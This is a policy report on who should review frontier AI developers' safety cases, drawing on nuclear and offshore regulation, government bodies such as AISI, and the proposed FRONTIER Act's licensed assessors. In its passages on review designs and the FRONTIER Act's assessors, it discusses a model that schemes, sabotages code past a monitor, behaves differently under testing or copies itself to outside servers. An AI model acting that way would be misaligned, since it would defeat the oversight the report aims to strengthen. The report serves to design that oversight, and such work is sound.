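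Australia runs a similar system but assigns it to a single specialized agency, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). The agency covers offshore safety, well integrity and environmental management, and industry levies fund it. An operator must have an accepted safety case for each facility, and it gets a chance to revise an unsatisfactory case before NOPSEMA finally rejects it. The operator must also show that it consulted its workers about the case, which gives the regulator a source of information besides management. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer to consult the engineers who built and tested a model, and to record where they disagreed with the case.

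### What acceptance certifies

Under its guidance on the offshore regulations, HSE accepts a safety case when it judges that the measures in the case, taken as a whole, are likely to achieve compliance with the law if the operator carries them out as described. Acceptance does not mean that HSE has declared the installation safe, checked every calculation, or promised that the operator will follow the case.

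Conditions on a platform can differ greatly from what its safety case describes. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations with accepted safety cases and found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. Many operators had not maintained the equipment as they had said they would. Dallas gives nuclear inspectors the same warning and tells them to check claims against the actual plant, preferably by inspection.

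An operator remains responsible for safety after the regulator accepts its safety case. ONR's draft principles put the prime responsibility for safety on the licence holder, which cannot delegate it to a supplier or anyone else. An AI developer with an accepted safety case would be strongly tempted to advertise the acceptance as a government safety certificate. A regulator could prevent this by stating in each decision which claims it examined, which it took on trust, and what the developer must keep doing to keep the acceptance valid.

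### Whether safety case regimes reduce accidents

British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. This is encouraging but limited evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were rare to begin with. Suppose that under the old rules they would have happened at random, once every 25 years on average. Even if safety cases had achieved nothing, the chance of having none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect would be e^(−33/25), or about 27%.

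The effect of safety cases is hard to isolate because other things changed at the same time. A new regulator took over offshore safety just before safety cases became compulsory, and the government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines soon after the disaster. Operators had also seen a competitor lose a platform and 167 people, which must have led some to take safety more seriously regardless of the law.

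Smaller oil and gas leaks happen often enough to show a trend, and HSE has recorded them since the early 1990s. They have become less common, which is consistent with the regime helping, but the industry's own campaigns against leaks and the closure of platforms could also have contributed. A company that prevents small leaks might also still be bad at preventing a rare explosion.

Buhl and colleagues attribute the shortage of empirical evidence on safety cases partly to the nature of risk. Practitioners' favorable opinion does not fill the gap, because they have spent their careers writing and reviewing safety cases, and they too see very few disasters. The design changes at Hinkley Point are more direct evidence that review finds real flaws and that inspectors can improve a design. No one knows how many accidents the changes prevented, and a different system, such as detailed rules, might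 have caught some of the same flaws.

This record supports, at most, the conclusion that review by regulator staff is workable and probably helps, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain. An AI regulator could get better evidence by planning from the start to measure its effect, for example by planting known errors in practice cases and counting how many its inspectors find.

### Known failures and how regulators respond

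The oldest complaint is that companies write safety cases to satisfy the regulator and then don't use them. The standard example is the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft in 2006, which killed 14 people. Its safety case had become paperwork, and the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Nimrod had no outside regulator comparable to ONR, so the fault lay more with the habit of producing a case for approval than with the presence of inspectors. ONR's guide for inspectors now includes an appendix on the accident.

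ONR responds that the operator owns the safety case and should write it for the people who run the plant. It cites Lord Cullen, who said after a later inquiry into a rail crash that such regimes are meant to get people thinking hard about how to lower risks. This is good advice, but a company that needs permission will still write with the inspector in mind. A regulator can at least check whether anyone uses the case. For example, if an AI developer's safety case depends on staff reviewing suspicious requests within an hour, those staff should know about the limit, and records should show whether they meet it.

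Excessive length is another known problem. A safety case can include thousands of pages of impressive test results but contain almost no explanation of why they show that the system is safe. Dallas tells inspectors to be wary of cases with vast amounts of evidence and very little argument, and not to be too reluctant to reject a badly structured one. Yet cases have kept getting longer, and ONR is partly to blame because every query it raises encourages another document.

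ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) describes a plan to make safety cases practical documents again, so that they help operators run plants safely. ONR expects the new methods to be fully in place by mid-2027. Its draft principles run to about 120 pages, compared with 225 for its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). It is too early to know whether the cases themselves will get shorter. Language models make it easy to produce long, plausible documents, and ONR now expects operators to disclose where AI had a substantial influence on a case. AI developers have the best of these tools, so a regulator may want to set a page limit on the main argument of their safety cases.

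Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. Before Piper Alpha, the Department of Energy had a conflict of interest, since a strict safety decision could reduce the production it was supposed to promote. In 2009, a well at Australia's Montara oil field in the Timor Sea blew out and leaked for more than ten weeks. The Northern Territory's government regulated the well at the time, and the official inquiry found that the government's relationship with the company had become too comfortable.

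Britain and Australia both responded by moving the work to a more independent agency. Britain gave it to HSE, and Australia made its national offshore regulator responsible for wells, then turned that regulator into NOPSEMA. Dallas also insists that operators' deadlines may affect which case an inspector looks at first, but not how thoroughly the inspector examines it. This rule is easier to follow if the inspector's agency has no stake in the outcome.

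British nuclear policy may now be moving the other way. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) partly blames risk aversion for the industry's high costs and delays. The government accepted all 47 of its recommendations in March 2026. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government plans a law that would let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its work. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), from the London chambers 39 Essex, asks how far the reforms might weaken regulatory independence.

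The taskforce has a point, because delaying a safe reactor can also do harm, for instance by keeping coal or gas plants running longer. But someone other than the safety inspector could weigh the benefit of building it sooner. If inspectors have to consider growth while judging whether a design is safe, outsiders can't tell whether they accepted a weak argument because it was good enough or because the project was important. The same problem would arise if a government asked its AI reviewers to consider national competitiveness.

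Finally, a regulator needs people who understand the technology, and most of them have worked in the industry. They may share its assumptions or hope to return to it. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) refers to a skills shortage across the sector, so the regulator can't turn away everyone with industry experience. ONR requires inspectors to report conflicts of interest, and managers can then reconsider whether those inspectors should do the assessment. Senior specialists in each field check that standards are consistent, and colleagues review one another's reports.

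These checks are sensible but mostly internal. For example, the head of the HPR1000 assessment program commissioned a review of the program's governance, and ONR staff carried it out. People who trained in the same industry may also overlook the same things, even when none of them has a conflict of interest. Reviewers from other fields could help catch what they miss.

### What carries over to frontier AI

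Some conditions that make staff review workable in nuclear power also hold for frontier AI. There are few companies to regulate, so one agency can get to know each of them well and compare their practices. The possible harm is large enough to justify an expensive review. A leading developer could pay for a review that cost as much as the HPR1000 assessment, and a charging agreement like ONR's would spare the public budget. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) drew lessons from seven American regimes for enforcing security standards, including in the nuclear and chemical industries, and found that weak institutional capacity or weak enforcement made such regimes less effective. Good reviewers therefore also need enough money and authority to do their work.

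ONR's working methods should also work for AI. An inspector can write down what a good safety case for a new model would contain before reading the developer's version. A deep thin slice would suit AI evaluations especially well, since a reviewer could trace one claimed result through the test questions, raw outputs, scoring and model version. The DeepMind reviewers noticed that many of the company's tests overlapped through this kind of close study.

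The pace of AI development is much harder to deal with. The HPR1000 assessment took five years, and ONR expected its assessment of Rolls-Royce's small reactor to take 57 months. DeepMind thought its safety case on scheming would hold for about four months. A regulator that copied the nuclear timetable would approve models long after their developers had replaced them.

ONR's practice of examining only what has changed might help. A regulator could review a developer's general approach to safety once, in depth, and then check whether the old argument still applies to each new model. This saves time only if reviewers can tell which changes matter. Engineers can usually trace which systems a new pump will affect. But more training can improve many of a model's abilities at once, including some that nobody thought to test, and a safety argument that relied on the model being bad at any of them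 would fail. A developer would need to repeat the relevant tests after further training, even if it had changed nothing else.

The lack of settled engineering knowledge is probably a deeper obstacle. Dallas explains that inspectors usually judge whether risks are low enough by comparing the case with "relevant good practice", meaning methods that have already passed assessment. A nuclear inspector can draw on national and international standards for welds, emergency power and much else. There is no comparable accepted practice for showing that a model is not scheming, or that its safeguards will withstand determined attackers. An AI inspector would have to decide much more from first principles, so two competent inspectors would be more likely to disagree.

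Nuclear inspectors also have decades of operating data showing roughly how often pumps, valves and diesel generators fail, which they can use to check an operator's estimate of the chance of an accident. Reviewers of a new AI model have test results and a few months of experience with earlier models that behaved differently. AI companies record enormous numbers of interactions, which could provide good data on common failures such as successful jailbreaks. These records would provide little evidence about rare catastrophes, or about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

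Regulator staff could find missing hazards, unsupported inferences and badly designed tests in AI safety cases from the start, by reasoning carefully and examining the evidence. They could not yet give the kind of assurance that ONR gives about a reactor, because much of that comes from standards and experience that the AI field has not had time to build up. A regulator would begin to build up those standards and that experience by recording why it accepted or rejected each case and what happened afterward.

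## Government staff as reviewers of frontier AI

Three government bodies already examine frontier AI models: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. None of them can hold back a model until its safety case satisfies their inspectors, as the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can with a reactor. AISI has testing experience but no legal powers, and CAISI has no legal powers and little money. The AI Office has legal powers, but the Commission could not fully use them until August 2026.

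### What the three bodies can do today

AISI's main job is to test new models for harmful capabilities before and after release, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI as part of a wider package (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

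No law requires developers to give AISI their models, so the institute depends on their goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can still test any model that the public can download. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A reviewer could use such results to check a developer's claim that releasing a model adds little risk because attackers can already get something similar for free.

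CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, also tests models only when developers agree. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers this too little to assess models systematically. ONR spent about £8 million a year on one reactor design, so CAISI has only somewhat more to cover all frontier models in the United States. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute and an early draft of a House bill proposed the same figure.

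The AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can tell the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the office's approval before releasing a model, but those that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice agreed to send the office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable, which makes it close to a safety case.

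Reviewing a safety case differs from testing a model because the reviewer also has to judge the argument. The DeepMind reviewers ran no tests. A government that gave this work to its testing institute would therefore need to hire some people with a background in safety engineering or audit, as well as machine learning researchers.

Government staff can use classified information more easily than almost any outside reviewer. Suppose a developer argues that no terrorist group has the laboratory skills to act on its model's advice about pathogens. An intelligence agency might know of a group that does. Sexton wants intelligence agencies to take part in model reviews for this kind of reason.

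### Three designs for a government reviewer

A government could use its staff as desk reviewers, as supervisors who question the company all year, or as examiners who work inside it.

| Design | What goes in | What the staff do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk reviewer | The safety case, its evidence and the developer's written answers | Look for defeaters and check whether the evidence supports the claims | Objections, and advice to accept, reject or return the case |
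| Supervisor | Regular reports, plus internal documents, interviews and data that the staff request | Follow the company continuously and investigate anything that looks wrong | Informal guidance, required changes, a delayed release or, in extreme cases, a revoked license |
| Resident examiners | Full access to the developer's facilities and models, and a government scale of hazard levels | Test safeguards while the company is building the model | Findings on whether the safeguards match the hazard level |

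A developer might use its newest model internally to write code and claim in its safety case that monitoring software would catch the model if it tried to sabotage that code. The DeepMind reviewers could not check whether the company's monitoring worked.

A desk reviewer could ask how many planted sabotage attempts the monitor had caught, and might reasonably object that all of the attempts were crude. But the reviewer would not learn that engineers had switched the monitor off for one busy team unless the developer mentioned it.

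Desk review is the cheapest design. Suppose five developers each release three important models a year, and each model needs a separate case for each of four kinds of risk. If each case takes four person-months to review, as in the DeepMind review, the work would need 20 full-time reviewers. This is probably an underestimate, since the DeepMind team did only one round of criticism. But a government could start with a team of this size.

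**Continuous supervision.** A supervisor would be more likely to learn that the monitor had been switched off. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a paper by Wills published by the research organization GovAI, proposes a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Government staff could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. They could also decide how to respond to what they found. If the monitor was off, they might ask the company to turn it back on, but they could delay the release if it happened again.

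Wills bases this approach on bank supervision. Bank supervisors usually begin by assessing how well a bank manages its own risks, then investigate a few questions in depth. An AI supervisor could similarly start by asking how the company decides that a safety test is good enough. Its staff could then try to reproduce a surprising result. They would not have to reproduce every test, or wait for the next safety case to ask questions.

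This matters most for internal deployment. A developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, so a reviewer who first sees the model when the developer applies to release it publicly has missed that period. Wills expects supervisors to find out about new capabilities while only the company knows about them, and to watch how developers use their own AI tools.

Supervision needs more people. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people. If each person cost £250,000 a year including overheads, the bill would be at most £25 million a year. That is small next to the cost of developing frontier models, and recruiting 100 suitable people would be harder than funding them.

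Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors concentrated on one bank at a time and neglected the risks banks created for each other. They now do more "horizontal" examinations, in which they ask several companies the same question. An AI regulator could do this from the start, for example by asking every developer how it checks whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Comparing the answers would show the regulator which developer had the weakest checks and help it decide what to expect of all of them.

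*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy paper from November 2026, proposes a team of resident federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to the company's facilities and models and review safeguards during development. The paper compares them to the Pentagon staff who work in defense contractors' factories. The examiners would deal only with national security, not with content moderation or business decisions.

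Examiners would also have a standard to apply. Under the proposal, several federal agencies would spend six months writing a scale of hazard levels, like the biosafety levels for laboratories, with required safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Six months seems optimistic, because biosafety levels rest on long experience with known pathogens, whereas experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model could escape human control. If the scale were badly wrong, examiners could certify that a company had all the required safeguards for a model that was still dangerous. They should therefore review the safety case as well as the list of safeguards.

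The paper does not give examiners an explicit power to block a release. In the example, they could try to sneak bad code past the monitor themselves and find out within a day that the monitor had failed, but someone else with authority would have to decide what to do next.

Placing reviewers inside AI companies has support in both the United States and Britain. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants the United States to require embedded independent reviewers right away. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that independent experts should check how developers manage risks and might work inside the labs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham did not say who would employ these experts, and they would not have to be government employees to be independent.

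Stationing government staff at an AI company is probably less important than giving them the right to ask it anything. A nuclear inspector has to be at the plant to look at a valve, but most of the evidence about a model is documents, logs and test results, which a supervisor can read elsewhere. One US banking regulator stations staff at large banks, while British regulators mostly don't. An AI supervisor could visit the company for work that needs the model's internal files and otherwise work from its own office.

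Supervision with some on-site testing therefore looks like the best of these designs for getting evidence that the developer would not volunteer. But supervisors who have spent a year with a company may have absorbed its assumptions, so they should not be the only ones to judge its safety case. A regulator could give the finished case to two or three desk reviewers who had not worked with that developer. These reviewers would notice when an argument made sense only to insiders, and the supervisors could tell them whether its factual claims were true.

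### Separating the regulator from the tester

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, identifies ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. British authorities have no legal right to see a model before release. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and no one has adequate power to halt a deployment. The committee proposes a regulator separate from AISI, with AISI as its technical adviser. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for a new oversight body (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

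One argument for separating technical assessment from regulatory decisions is that AISI can estimate how much a model would help someone attack a hospital's computers, but whether the public should accept that risk is a political judgment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to make such judgments. If AISI made them, people who disliked a decision would have a reason to attack the science behind it.

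Separation may also help AISI get information. Developers might speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish them, and the scientists could publish a worrying but uncertain result without ordering anyone to act. The refusals Kelly described weaken this argument, since the companies reportedly withheld models from a body that already could not punish them. Parliament would need to create a legal right of access whichever body enforced the rules.

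The main drawback is that the regulator might not understand its adviser's advice. ONR keeps its specialists and its decision-maker in one organization, so the person who signs the decision can ask the specialists what a doubtful test result means. Two bodies would take longer, and after a disaster each could blame the other. A separate regulator would therefore need some technical staff of its own to challenge AISI's advice, though they would not have to rerun its tests. With that addition, the committee's proposal seems sensible for Britain, because AISI already exists and is good at research. A country starting from nothing would have less reason to create two bodies.

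The government has not committed to a regulator. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The principles Burnham announced on November 30 included independent verification, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said they echoed much of its report. But the official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), only offers AISI's help to companies that want an independent evaluation. Rough notes that before the 2024 election Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and that the government has not introduced a law to create them.

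### Pay and expertise

Governments usually cannot match what AI companies pay, but Wills says they can offer talented people a chance to serve the public and make important decisions. AISI's record supports this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has recruited top technical people despite paying less than the private sector.

A regulator may not match AISI's success in recruiting specialists. AISI offers interesting research and early access to new models, while a regulator's staff would spend more time reading, attending meetings and arguing with lawyers. CAISI is a less encouraging example, as Sexton says that observers across the political spectrum consider it understaffed. A regulator could charge developers for reviews, as ONR does, and use the fees to pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants. It could also borrow AISI's researchers for a few months at a time, so that they could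 work on a safety case without giving up research.

A competent reviewer can often spot a gap in a safety case without being able to build the model, so the regulator does not need to outmatch the developer's whole staff. But reviewers do need enough expertise to tell when the developer is evading a technical question, so a few excellent technical experts would probably be more useful than a large team of generalists.

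### Capture

Wills warns that regulatory capture is a particular risk when the companies pay much better than the regulator. Resident examiners would be the most exposed because they would see the developer's staff every day and might come to trust them too much.

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The MP Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan. The case suggests that developers want to hire the people a government relies on for AI expertise. It is not evidence that anyone reviewed a model leniently, because ARIA does not review safety cases.

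Governments can also come to depend on the companies' products. In October, HM Treasury announced up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new government biosecurity laboratory. The ministers who announced the credits would find it more awkward to block a release by either company. AISI itself has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. A regulator could reduce the problem by refusing gifts and credits and publishing a list of those that other parts of the government accept.

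Nuclear and financial regulators can also move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, require a gap of several years before a supervisor joins a company they oversaw, and assign someone to argue against the team's conclusion. Some of these measures would make hiring harder. Many machine learning researchers would never apply for a government job that barred them from working for any leading developer for three years after they left. A narrower rule, barring people only from companies whose safety cases they had reviewed, would still remove the most direct temptation to favor a future employer.

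Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect. Supervisors often promise confidentiality in return for candid answers, so outsiders cannot see whether the supervisors asked hard questions. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A law could let the developer request redactions but let the regulator decide. The regulator should publish at least its objections and its reasons for dropping them.

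Employees can be a useful check too. When the committee opened its inquiry in October, former OpenAI and Anthropic staff testified that they had left over safety concerns, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Supervisors with a right to interview staff privately could hear such concerns before people resigned. Supervisors would also be harder to mislead if they regularly spoke to engineers as well as the company's policy team.

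### Political interference

A government reviewer works for politicians who may want to help one company or punish another. Sexton thinks giving CAISI authority over releases would make White House interference easier. In June 2026 the administration suspended access to an Anthropic model without a systematic evaluation, after another company reported a jailbreak. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way.

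This is a reason to limit the government's discretion, but not to keep it out of reviews, since the White House already influences releases. If a statute required the reviewer to state its objections in writing and apply the same tests to every developer, outsiders could more easily notice when a decision was political.

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) favors an independent agency with several members, perhaps five, which would be more deliberative and less exposed to political pressure. But the Supreme Court has largely rejected independent agencies, apart from the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others, so Sunstein thinks Congress probably lacks the authority to create one. The president could publicly promise not to fire members without good cause. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it would hurt the president politically.

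Britain has no equivalent constitutional barrier, so Parliament can give a regulator's officials the final decision by statute. This gives British MPs a further reason to prefer a regulator to a ministerial veto. In the United States, it is difficult to insulate an agency from the president, which is one of the better arguments for licensing private assessors, although the commerce secretary would still make the final decision under the FRONTIER Act.

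### The security of the regulator's files

Wills also warns that a supervisor with access to sensitive information becomes a target for hackers. A regulator's files might describe unpatched weaknesses in several developers' safeguards, which would make them more useful to an attacker than any one company's files. If the regulator held copies of the models, a single break-in could be catastrophic.

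The British Prime Minister's Office reported in November that someone had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with AI tools. Burnham also said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. A regulator could have better security than an ordinary department, but it would be unwise to assume so.

Reviewers can avoid much of the risk by examining the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and taking away only their conclusions. They rarely need their own copy of a model. But the developer then controls the computers they use. It could watch which tests they run and prepare for them next time, or give them a slightly different model from the one it plans to release. Reviewers should keep some tests secret until the day they use them, and record a digital fingerprint of the model so they can later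 check that the developer released the same one.

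## Accredited outside assessors

A government can license private firms to examine frontier developers and rely on their reports instead of building a large review team of its own. The most detailed American proposal for this is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create federally licensed private assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and require the biggest developers to hire one.

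Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, spent August pushing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models. By early December, Lori Trahan, who had led the July bill with Obernolte, had produced a revised version. Hashim and colleagues write that it still relies on IVOs but does not override stronger state laws, and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce either version. The July text sets out the IVO system in detail, though the revision may have changed parts of it.

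### Which developers the bill covers

The bill has three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
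| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

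Spending and computing power are only rough measures of how dangerous a model is. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which seems like a mistake because developers may learn to train dangerous models more cheaply. AISI's tests of open models suggest that a developer spending well under $10 billion might soon have a model as capable as one that worried an IVO.

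### Following a framework and being safe enough

Under the bill, the yearly auditor determines whether a developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework. The IVO judges the quality of that framework and of the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will investigate any suspicious action by an internally deployed model within a week. An auditor can check this by sampling the logs. Someone challenging the safety case would ask why a week is fast enough when a model might copy itself to an outside server in an hour. The developer could pass every audit without having an answer. It could also make audits easier to pass by promising less, for instance that staff will investigate "promptly".

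In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) think compliance reviews are worth having. The reviews can make companies more likely to keep their promises and reassure people inside and outside the company that it has kept them. They also cost money, create security risks and may damage the company's reputation. The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so a company could start small.

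A compliance review can also support a safety case. Many safety cases depend on staff following a procedure, and an auditor can supply evidence that they do.

State laws mostly do not require outside assessors to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers disclose how they use outside assessors, but do not make them hire any. Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit, and California's September laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs) and auditors would make it easier to require more later.

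The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area, including audits and independent verification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted. Under that version, a large developer with $2 billion in revenue would have had a federal compliance audit but no IVO, and no state could have required one.

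An assessor's conclusions are also worth less when it has to take more on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit takes on trust. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a developer's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

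Brundage and colleagues define auditing as work based on deep access to non-public information, so the outside review of DeepMind's safety case would not count as an audit. The FRONTIER Act does not use these levels, although the access it gives IVOs could allow more than a brief visit. A regulator could require assessors to state the level on the first page of each report, so that readers don't assume that three weeks of interviews would protect against a dishonest company.

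### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would apply a surprisingly weak standard. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a developer expects $200 billion in benefits from a model that has a 10% chance of helping someone kill 1,000 people. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 × $13 million, or $1.3 billion, and the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues instead required the chance of an event that deadly to be below one in ten million per year.

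An IVO could try to apply a stricter standard, but the developer would have good grounds to object. The definition also requires safety assessors to forecast economic benefits. They have no special ability to do this, and the developer will tend to exaggerate the benefits. A better law would have IVOs estimate the risk and explain their uncertainty. An accountable official could then decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and would have to defend that decision in public.

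### From license to assessment

A firm that wants to become an IVO must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan describes the firm's tests and other methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe fixes and check that developers make them, and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts can advise on these decisions.

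Each firm proposes its own methods, so one IVO might spend most of its time attacking models while another mostly reviews documents. This allows experimentation in a field without settled methods, but it also lets a developer look for the licensed firm whose methods are least likely to reveal embarrassing problems.

The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who must require IVOs to disclose their funding and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. For the yearly auditor, the bill itself prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits pay that depends on the auditor's findings. Oddly, the sections on IVOs contain neither rule, though the Under Secretary could add both by regulation.

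A very large developer then chooses and hires its IVO. The text doesn't set a minimum contract length, require developers to change assessors after some years, or stop a developer from dismissing an IVO that gave it a bad report. US law is stricter about audits of public companies. The partner in charge of an audit has to step aside after five years, and a committee of independent directors hires the audit firm, so executives can't replace it with a friendlier one on their own.

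The access rules are much better. A developer must let its IVO see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems whenever reasonably necessary. The assessment covers internal use of models as well as public release. Within a few days, an IVO could settle some of the questions that the DeepMind reviewers had to leave open, such as whether the company's monitoring worked.

Developers may impose only narrow security rules on IVOs, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If a rule prevents the IVO from checking something important, the report must describe the restriction. A yearly auditor might have a harder time, because a developer could require it to work on-site and forbid it to take notes.

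At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report lists any weaknesses and recommends fixes, and the partner in charge certifies that it omits nothing material. The developer publishes a redacted copy, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that officials consider too broad.

A bad report would not stop the developer from releasing a model. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or not responding to its report. The Under Secretary could make some fixes compulsory by regulation, but the bill contains no general duty to fix what the IVO finds. IVO assessment therefore lacks the force of a British nuclear inspector's review. In practice, much of the pressure to fix problems might come from publicity, since a developer might not want to explain to customers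 or investors why it ignored its own assessor.

The exception is an imminent catastrophic risk, which an IVO must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO determines that such a risk exists, not when it sees the first alarming test result. An assessor that did not want to upset a client could therefore put off the determination for weeks by continuing to investigate. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the IVO to report the evidence within a few days, even if it has not decided what the evidence means.

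### How an assessor loses its license

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license after finding that its plan was misleading, that it had seriously departed from the plan or lost its independence, or that its methods were obsolete. An IVO could also lose its license for violating its other duties under the Act.

One ground for revoking an IVO's license is that a model it verified has failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem in a report and recommended fixes that would have been adequate, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make those fixes, not because of any flaw in the IVO's own work.

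Suppose an IVO reports that a model's filter against biological weapons advice fails in other languages, and recommends testing it in fifty of them. The developer tests only five, and someone later gets dangerous instructions in a sixth. The IVO would probably keep its license, but would probably lose it if it had recommended testing only those five.

The exception gives an IVO a strong reason to put its concerns in writing. Without it, an IVO could lose its business because a client ignored its advice. The exception might encourage assessors to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, but a long list would not help much, because the IVO must also have recommended an adequate fix. The Under Secretary could discourage such lists by requiring IVOs to rank their findings.

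The ground for revocation does not require a disaster, so the Under Secretary could act as soon as evidence showed that a verified model was unsafe. But someone has to produce that evidence, and neither the IVO nor the developer will want to.

Revocation matters more because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The exception is for death or serious physical injury, where a plaintiff would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable argument for this immunity, since no firm could pay for a catastrophe and few insurers would cover one, but it removes a pressure that keeps financial auditors careful.

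A regulator may also be reluctant to revoke a license if only two or three firms hold one. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large audit firms remained. Three years later, US prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, partly because an indictment might have left only three. Fines and temporary bans on taking new clients would be more believable threats than revocation alone.

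### Whether paid assessors go easy

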